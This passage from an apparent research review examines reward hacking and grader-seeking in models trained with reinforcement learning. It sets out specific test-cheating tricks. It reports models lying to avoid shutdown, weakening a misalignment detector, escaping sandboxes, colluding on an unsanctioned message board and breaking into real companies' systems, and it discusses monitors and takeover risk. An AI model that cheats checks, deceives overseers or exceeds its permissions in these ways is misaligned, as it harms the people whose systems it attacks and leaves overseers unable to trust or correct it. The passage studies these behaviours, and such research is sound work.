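As an invented example, if the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The conflict between the two authorities matters because a model told only that graders like a style might infer that users like it too.

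The grader gap tended to grow over o3's capabilities training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed small and fairly flat, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* used a simpler method and found a similar change. The model increasingly favored hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training went on.

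The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended strongly on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or task completion. The early checkpoint's behaviour changed much less.

The team checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its average grader gap on the coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model, which suggests that the method measures something real. But the evidence about growth during training comes from one run of one model, and the procedure itself teaches the model about graders. It shows that the late checkpoint will do what a grader rewards once it has learned what that is, not that it works this out unprompted in ordinary use.

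Højmark and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported related signs in its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, which could affect its behavior. Neither result measures whether a model sides with its grader against its developers.

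The reward-seeking study of o3 still comes closest to showing the outcome that Bostrom's argument depends on. A model that looks for what its grader rewards and puts that ahead of its instructions has something like a goal that carries over between tasks. Such a goal is well short of a plan to seize computers, and the study doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or for some other purpose.

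### The missing control

Every model in these studies had read about AI before its reinforcement learning began, since web text contains discussions of training, graders, safety tests and deceptive machines. OLMo rarely mentioned a test after pretraining, but it may still have learned the idea. Reinforcement learning clearly made models use such ideas more, but it is much less clear whether it could have produced them without that text.

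To separate the effects of checkable rewards from those of pretraining, researchers could pretrain two models on the same text, with everything about AI removed for one of them, and then give both the same rewards for mathematics and code. If the model that hadn't read about AI came to reason about whatever accepts its answers, perhaps in terms as strange as "watchers", checkable rewards could create at least part of situational awareness. If only the other model did so, pretraining on text about AI would seem essential. None of the studies above includes this comparison.

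*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect the second result. It trained models on artificial reasoning tasks to control what they saw at each stage. The models carried reasoning over to a new context only if they had seen at least a little of that context in pretraining. But recognising that one is being tested is different from applying arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting, and a checker, unlike an unseen context, is present throughout training.

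The experiment would be hard to do well. Removing every mention of AI from trillions of tokens is probably impossible. The filtered model might also have no words for what it had learned, so researchers would have to measure its behaviour, for instance by marking some tasks with a cue that means "graded" and checking whether the model works differently on them. But Ofria's organisms behaved differently when tested despite having no concept of a tester, so a difference in behaviour alone wouldn't establish situational awareness.

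An experiment that needs less compute could start from OLMo's pretrained checkpoint. Researchers could take the training examples that the model learns to imitate, remove every response that mentions a test, and then repeat the later stages of training. If reinforcement learning still increased test awareness, copying from DeepSeek-R1 could not fully explain it.

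## Whether learning to cheat a grader spreads to other misconduct

A prover that fakes proofs is mostly a nuisance if it learns no other misconduct. LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers measured how cheating affected its proofs, but not whether its behaviour changed elsewhere. Other research gives some reason to think it could. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without pointing out the flaws, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour produces many others, is usually called emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) treats learning to cheat on checkable rewards as another route to it.

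### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reports the main experiment on cheating. Anthropic took a pretrained model and trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments used to develop Claude.

According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover cheats by itself. The researchers therefore told the model about some. The UK AI Security Institute later copied the set-up, and Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, list three cheats that worked in it:

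- returning an object that counts as equal to anything the tests compare it with
- ending the program with a success code before the tests run
- adding a configuration file that changes every test result to "passed"

In some runs, Anthropic described the cheats to the model in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a task. In others, it first trained the model on invented news articles, blog posts and research papers about the cheats, and left them out of the prompt. Training on these documents did not by itself make the model misbehave.

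During reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat pervasively. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model's scores on all of Anthropic's misalignment tests rose sharply at the exact point when it learned to cheat. Nobody had trained it to do any of the things those tests measured.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a test that asked the model about its goals. In a sample of its reasoning, the model wrote that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers. It reasoned that admitting this would get it shut down, so it made up a plausible lie about wanting to help people. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

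In another test, the model worked as a customer service agent, and one customer's request contained a coded message from a group of hackers who offered to free the model from its constraints if it built them a back door. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* gives an example in which the model refused only because it judged the risk of getting caught too high. It knew it was in a training environment and expected a bad alignment grade if it accepted. A researcher who looked only at the model's actions would have recorded the refusal as good behaviour.

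Anthropic also tried to repair the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. The model then behaved well in ordinary chat but stayed misaligned in programming tasks.

The experiment provides evidence about what can happen once cheating has begun to earn reward, but little about how readily a model would find the cheats, because Anthropic supplied them.

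### Permission to cheat

The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. Anthropic had introduced this method, called inoculation prompting, in a separate 2025 study of models that learn from flawed data. Developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leave the request out when they use the model. In the coding experiment, the model still learned to cheat, but it showed far less of the other misconduct. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating led to much more misconduct. Anthropic now uses inoculation in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating that the company fails to detect.

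The usual explanation is that permission changes what cheating implies about the model. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that a model can act as either of two characters it knows from its reading, a decent assistant or a rule-breaker, and that it starts with a 1% chance of being the rule-breaker. The rule-breaker cheats half the time whatever the prompt. The decent assistant cheats once in a thousand attempts when the prompt forbids it, and 40% of the time when the prompt allows it. After one instance of forbidden cheating, the probability of the rule-breaker is

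(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

After one instance of permitted cheating, it is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 1.2%.

Training strengthens whatever in the network made the rewarded action likely, though it doesn't literally perform this calculation. If the prompt forbids cheating and cheating is rewarded anyway, training is more likely to strengthen something associated with rule-breaking in general.

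Jose and Stastny reproduced both the spread and the remedy in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using 103 programming problems that altered tests had made impossible. Models that learned to cheat scored higher on a combined measure of ten kinds of misconduct. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

They then tried giving permission in advance, by training the model before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to speak well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But what a model says about cheating is evidently a poor guide to what it will learn from doing it. Once this model had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five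 runs without the documents.

### Weaker and missing effects in other models

Golechha and colleagues trained four open models, two from OLMo 3 and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on competitive programming problems that allowed the same three cheats. Most of the models learned to cheat in most settings, but wider misconduct appeared inconsistently. The table shows some of their most misaligned runs. In the last column's test, the model plays a trading assistant that will gain influence if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation.

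| Model | Source of the cheats | Average misconduct rate | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| OLMo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| OLMo 32B | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| OLMo 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |

One model framed a colleague in an alarming 65% of trials, but it scored 5.5% or less on the other tests. Some of its misconduct may not come from learning to cheat, since an OLMo 7B model given the same training without the chance to cheat also became slightly more misaligned. Inoculation prompts were also a less clear remedy. When the team tried six prompts on OLMo 7B, they saw the most misconduct on two of the tests with inoculation prompts.

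Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no spread from cheating to other misconduct. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on a wide range of coding tasks without describing any possible cheats, and both models found many. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

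The cheating carried over to some new tasks, including a chess game against a strong engine. In another new task, a model could finish its calculations faster by taking more processors than it was allowed, much as the machine in the Riemann story seizes computing power. The model cheated more often on this task as training went on, but mostly by the easier method of doing the calculations before the timer started.

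On Anthropic's six misalignment tests, however, both models scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test even before it learned to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke wider misconduct by adding a prompt describing cheating as profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable. The cheating rate dipped briefly and then recovered, but wider misconduct still did not appear.

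This could mean that the spread depends on having first read or been told about the cheats, or that the training was too short or too poorly tuned to produce it. Both models are capable of emergent misalignment, because they developed it when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on examples like those in Betley's experiment. One commenter on their post said that several groups had privately tried to produce the effect through reinforcement learning, failed, and published nothing. If that is true, the published results make the spread look more reliable than it is.

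### How often models cheat

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on another set called HCAST. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* suggests that visible scoring code may explain the gap. On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

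o3 cheated even though it could recognise that users didn't want it to. After it planned one cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On one task, it planned to cheat in 80% of runs both with the original instructions and when told not to cheat, though there were only 20 runs for each wording.

More recent models have not consistently improved on this. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks. One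 would expect this if honest solutions become rarer on harder tasks while exploits don't.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a METR benchmark. It also reports that the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix software bugs. The auditor judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

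These figures measure different things on different tasks, so they don't give an overall rate or trend. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. But a developer who trains a model on hard tasks with an imperfect checker should expect some cheating.

### What makes a model learn to cheat

Some models barely learn to cheat even when the checker is faulty. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

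Lack of skill was probably not the main reason. EleutherAI trained larger models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the checkers, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. This suggests that GPT-OSS was much more inclined to cheat, since both models were about equally able to.

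That inclination can come from a very small part of the training data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test for it in another, and let them edit both. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but this left in the roughly 1.2%, fewer than 200, that had passed by cheating. Most of the larger models then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one reached a cheating rate of 96%, though Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat. OLMo seems to have learned to talk about tests from DeepSeek-R1 in much the same way.

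Cheating can be less blatant than editing a test. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models some trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule sorted the given trains correctly. Some models passed without finding any pattern, by listing the eastbound trains by name. GPT-5 sometimes wrote such a list in the form of a rule, so it looked like a real answer.

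To expose this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. GPT-5-mini took 0 such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Every model that the researchers describe as trained with checkable rewards took shortcuts, and none of the others did. Those models differ in many other ways, so the better evidence is an experiment in which the researchers trained two copies of one model. The copy trained against the original checker increasingly took shortcuts, while the copy trained against the renaming checker did not. A mechanical fix to the checker removed the incentive without anyone having to judge the model's intent.

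### A bad character or an aim of scoring well?

There are two current explanations for why cheating spreads to other misconduct. The model may infer from its own cheating what kind of character it is, or it may learn a general aim of scoring well and lie or sabotage when that helps. Anthropic's researchers took their results as some support for the concern that models which learn to cheat may develop "reward-related goals" and pursue them in other situations.

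People usually cite the success of inoculation as evidence for the first explanation, but it fits the second almost as well. When the prompt forbids cheating, training favours a model that puts its score ahead of its instructions, because only such a model gets the reward. An obedient model also gets the reward if the prompt permits cheating.

Misconduct that earns no score is better evidence of spread. Betley's models were trained to imitate examples, without a grader, and they still became broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny also trained a model on documents claiming that AIs that cheat tend to favor consequentialist answers to moral questions, which judge an act by its results. After the model learned to cheat, it gave such answers much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. Nobody rewarded the model for these answers, so it seems to have adopted what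 it had read about AIs that cheat.

The study of o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI supports the second explanation, because the model increasingly did what it believed its grader wanted, even against its developers' wishes. Yudelson and Ivanov's models fit this explanation only partly. The models cheated more wherever the score was obvious, but in a maze task they rarely looked for the file containing the reward function, although they exploited it when they found it. A model with a strong general aim of scoring well should have looked for it more often. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models had mostly learned a set of tricks, with a mild preference for using them.

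I think both mechanisms are real and their strength varies between models. The character explanation better fits a model with the goal of hacking its developer's servers, because that would not raise its test scores. An aim of scoring well better explains o3's behavior.

### A prover that knows only mathematics

The two explanations' predictions differ most for a system that has never read about people. If misconduct spreads because a model identifies with a bad character, a prover trained only on mathematics should be able to exploit a flaw in Lean constantly without any change in its other behavior. It has no concept of a liar or a saboteur to identify with, and a prompt that forbids or permits cheating would mean nothing to it.

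*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows that a learner can cheat a grader without having a character. One of its learners was a table with an adjustable number for each of a fixed set of answer templates. Trained against faulty checkers, it kept earning high rewards while few of its answers were correct. Cheating could not spread to other misconduct in this learner, because all it could do was choose among the templates. In the same study, a simple search over templates for arithmetic answers earned an average reward of 0.97 with only 15% of the answers correct.

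In principle, a pure prover could develop an aim of scoring well, which for it would mean getting proofs accepted by any means. Given a new checker, it would look for gaps instead of repeating its old trick. This would make it a worse prover, but it would still lack the knowledge to deceive a person or disable a monitor. Training against a single checker also does little to encourage such a general aim, since remembering the trick that works is simpler.

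Researchers could test this by training one prover against a checker with a known gap and another against a sound one, then moving both to a checker with a different gap. If the first prover found the new gap much sooner, it would have learned something broader than how to exploit the original gap. As far as I know, nobody has run this experiment.

Most current provers, including LongCat-Flash-Prover and DeepSeek's, began as language models trained on general text, so both explanations could apply to them.

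### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto on the risk of AI takeover. He calls the risk within the next three years high (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at roughly even, though he stresses that any such number is subjective.

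According to the host's summary of the lectures, the danger comes from training that produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. According to Fakti's news report *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects this behavior to escalate until a system treats its restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles.

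The behavior of o3 and the cheating rates of 2026 support the first part of this argument well. The claim about penalties is also plausible, because a model still gets the full reward when its cheating goes undetected. METR warned of this in 2025 and recommended fixing the flaw in the scoring code instead of punishing the model. The evidence that the model would then turn against people is weaker. Anthropic's model weakened a tool meant to detect its misalignment, which is close to treating oversight as an obstacle, but Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated constantly and showed no sign of this.

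## OpenAI's agents and the ExploitGym benchmark, July 2026

A model that cheats its grader can do far more damage if it can reach other people's computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security exercises left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A mechanical check scored the exercises, and the agents broke in mainly to try to pass them. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

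### The exercises

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks built around real flaws in software such as browser engines and the Linux operating system. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) give an agent an input that triggers one of these flaws and ask it to turn that input into an attack that retrieves a flag. They don't have a solution for every task, because such attacks are very hard to write, and they acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible.

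In the published benchmark, a correct flag counts only if an AI judge reads the record of the run and finds that the agent used the flaw it was given. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in runs of up to two hours, but only 120 of them counted. When a flag didn't count, the agent had usually found an easier flaw nearby. A few agents had decided that the given flaw was useless and looked for another way in.

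Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often reached the same conclusion and stopped. Stopping is the right response to an impossible task, but the benchmark gives no credit for it.

OpenAI's internal version checked only the flag. The agents didn't know this, and their instructions said they would fail if they used any flaw other than the assigned one.

### The break-in

Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. To measure the most they could do, it turned off some of its usual safeguards and gave some agents enough budget to run for days. The agents had no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact one another.

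On July 8, agents began leaving each other unsanctioned notes in a shared software service. They also found a way onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they got into Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and linked it to the break-in the next day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

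### Unsolved tasks

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had failed all of their many attempts at 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. This fits the simple theory that the never-solved tasks were impossible without cheating.

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. But METR cites the benchmark authors' estimate that 30–40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible in the intended way, which is more than OpenAI's figure of 198. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's check also accepts a flag reached through another flaw. If so, some of the tasks that OpenAI counts as solved can't be solved in the intended way.

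### Longer runs and more agents

OpenAI also found that an agent could be more likely to join the message board and the attack when its task was harder or it reasoned more. Some agents had reasoning budgets far larger than OpenAI's products allow.

Longer runs can let an agent solve more tasks. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview six hours per task, it was still solving new ones well after the second hour. But a longer run also gives the agent more time to try something it shouldn't. As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent has a constant 1% chance each hour of testing the limits of its environment. It will do so at least once in about 10% of ten-hour runs and 63% of hundred-hour runs.

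Agents' inclination to use out-of-bounds methods may change too. OpenAI reports that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked, as one would expect if they tried the permitted methods first and ran out. The agent that started the main message board fits this description. It posted its first request for help about seven hours after finding that it could write to the shared service, and only after concluding that its task was impossible. OpenAI's results don't separate a change in inclination from the effect of having more time.

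The number of agents mattered partly because they could share exploits on a message board. The chance that every agent on the board got an exploit was roughly the chance that at least one agent found it, which grows with the number of agents. The usual sampling calculations leave out this effect because they assume isolated attempts, where one agent's success doesn't help the others.

Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. METR thinks the agents together reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, though they looked for a general way to fool the scorer and never found one.

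### Trouble during training

The behaviour began in tasks other than hacking exercises. In May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent reasoned for a long time, then tried and failed to get online through the shared software service. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it.

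OpenAI later used AI monitors to review the reasoning and actions from training runs behind the main model. The monitors found that agents cheated more as training went on, mostly by looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one of these runs, agents also increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply.

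One of OpenAI's examples shows how a reward can teach an agent to probe its environment. The agent had to publish a post on a test website so that it showed a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly. The result was scored as correct and earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the probing that had produced it.

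Willison (2026), in *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, suspects that the trouble starting in a training run is key to understanding what went wrong, and points to training with verifiable rewards. I think this is probably right, but the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of such rewards. OpenAI had also trained the main model specifically to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it hasn't published a comparison with a similar model that lacked this training. Nor does it say how many of the rewards were mechanical. The monitors searched with hindsight for behaviour like that in the incident, which makes them better at finding it but doesn't establish what caused it.

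### What the agents wanted

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. It found instead that most of them were trying to understand the scorer, though an agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
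|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classifier had to assign each agent a single main motive, that motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

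METR's explanation seems better. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Many were confident that their task had no solution. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an AI judge would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so information about the judge was more useful to them than a solution. Some agents also tried to mislead the automated scorer, though METR saw few signs that they wanted to deceive people.

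OpenAI's own summary supports much of this account and differs from it more in emphasis than in fact. In it, OpenAI says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the grader, even though they had found the correct flag days earlier.

OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include the judge that the agents expected. They could have submitted their flags and passed, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. A model that only repeated what had raised its score before would have been unlikely to go further. These agents acted on a belief about how the grader worked, much as the late o3 checkpoint did in the study of reward-seeking.

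Some agents ran experiments that they expected to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others, so a desire for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. OpenAI thinks their habit of communicating without permission came from training in which agents had worked together, and their willingness to make sacrifices may have a similar origin.

The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One noted this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical doubts rarely stopped an agent or made it more careful. In its search, it found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

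This was agency in a strong sense. The agents chose actions for their effects on systems outside the exercise, divided up the work, and sought access and credentials partly because these might be useful later. They also had a good deal of situational awareness, in that they knew they were AIs in an evaluation and took that into account in their plans.

### How much the investigation could establish

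Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and almost all the data came from July 7 to 13. They could not run the main model themselves. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading. They found that it made mistakes and often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They had no time to check the classifications of motive in detail, so the counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the percentages for motives.

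OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says it wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and redaction. But it stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI let it publish a good deal of embarrassing information.

### How this differs from searching for proofs

A specialised prover such as AlphaProof could not have done any of this. It probably faced far more impossible tasks in training than ExploitGym contains, but it could only respond by proposing another tactic. OpenAI's agents were general models that had learned about networks, benchmarks and graders from their training text. They had also trained on many kinds of task and worked with tools on a networked machine.

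The agents had been assigned to hack, so attacking a real company was a much smaller step than it would have been if they had been assigned to prove theorems. OpenAI had also removed the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work and the standing instructions that tell its products to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, restoring the usual instructions and the software around the model reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Instructions had a similarly large effect on how often GPT-5 cheated at impossible programming tasks.

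That is a big improvement, but it may not be enough with this many agents. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent started the main message board.

The hacking assignment also doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because agents have tried to get around their restrictions on other tasks. The ones that did so in May were working on a spreadsheet and a protein file. The internal OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, also sometimes tried to escape its sandbox when it reached the limits of what the sandbox allowed. OpenAI had trained that model to keep working for long periods without giving up.

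Proof search is moving in this direction as general models replace specialised provers. A general model that looks for a Lean proof in a terminal has most of what OpenAI's agents had, except the hacking assignment and perhaps network access. Lean removes one of the agents' motives, at least for a model that knows there is no hidden judge. But if the theorem is false and the model cannot report this, it is in much the same position as the agents given impossible tasks, and it may look for a way around the kernel.

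### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models in total.

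In each exercise, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access enabled. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

Blocked tasks seem to have contributed here too. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. An internal research model couldn't reach its target either and looked for others online. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

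Anthropic's incidents were much smaller than OpenAI's. In each run, a single agent worked for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the exercise. Claude didn't have to break out of its environment to get online. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was simulated.

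After further tests, Anthropic changed its mind and now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited the evidence in front of it. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorization.

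The attacks weren't easy to detect, even though they weren't concealed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed them. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. These are Anthropic's own findings, though METR has agreed to investigate independently. They don't cover a separate incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 had internet access by design in that incident.

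Anthropic's training data doesn't show the kind of rise OpenAI reported. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as those runs went on, and it has generally declined from one released model to the next. The two findings are compatible, because a model can probe its environment more often without getting worse at judging whether it is real. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic has since expanded its pre-release tests to include a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution.

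## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In the old thought experiment, a machine dismantles the Solar System to settle the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved it. The proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and specialists confirmed it the next day. Nobody has reported that Claude seized any resources in the process. How much we can learn from this about the thought experiment depends on what Claude did and how much of it Claude did alone.

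### The idea behind the proof

According to the Riemann hypothesis, the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. If you add the natural logarithm of p for each whole number up to X that is a power of a prime p, the total, called a von Mangoldt sum, is close to X. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error is never much larger than √X (a million when X is a trillion), ignoring logarithmic factors.

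Alpöge built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at every solution, there are at most ten solutions. But mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, which they can't do with whole numbers.

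Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge's substitute is a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out that the chain needs about √X links for a sum up to X, or about a million for a sum up to a trillion. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since set out the core argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. As a toy example, a positive whole number divisible by both 2^10 and 3^10 must be at least 6^10, about 60 million, so showing that it is also smaller than that gives a contradiction.

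### Six weeks with a human steering

According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work began on 6 October. Alpöge and Claude tried various approaches and made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods. A day later, they reached the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques from a toy problem and steered the work to a setting where they might apply. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, might make no sense. *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* (Off the Kuff) quotes a press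 report in which the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

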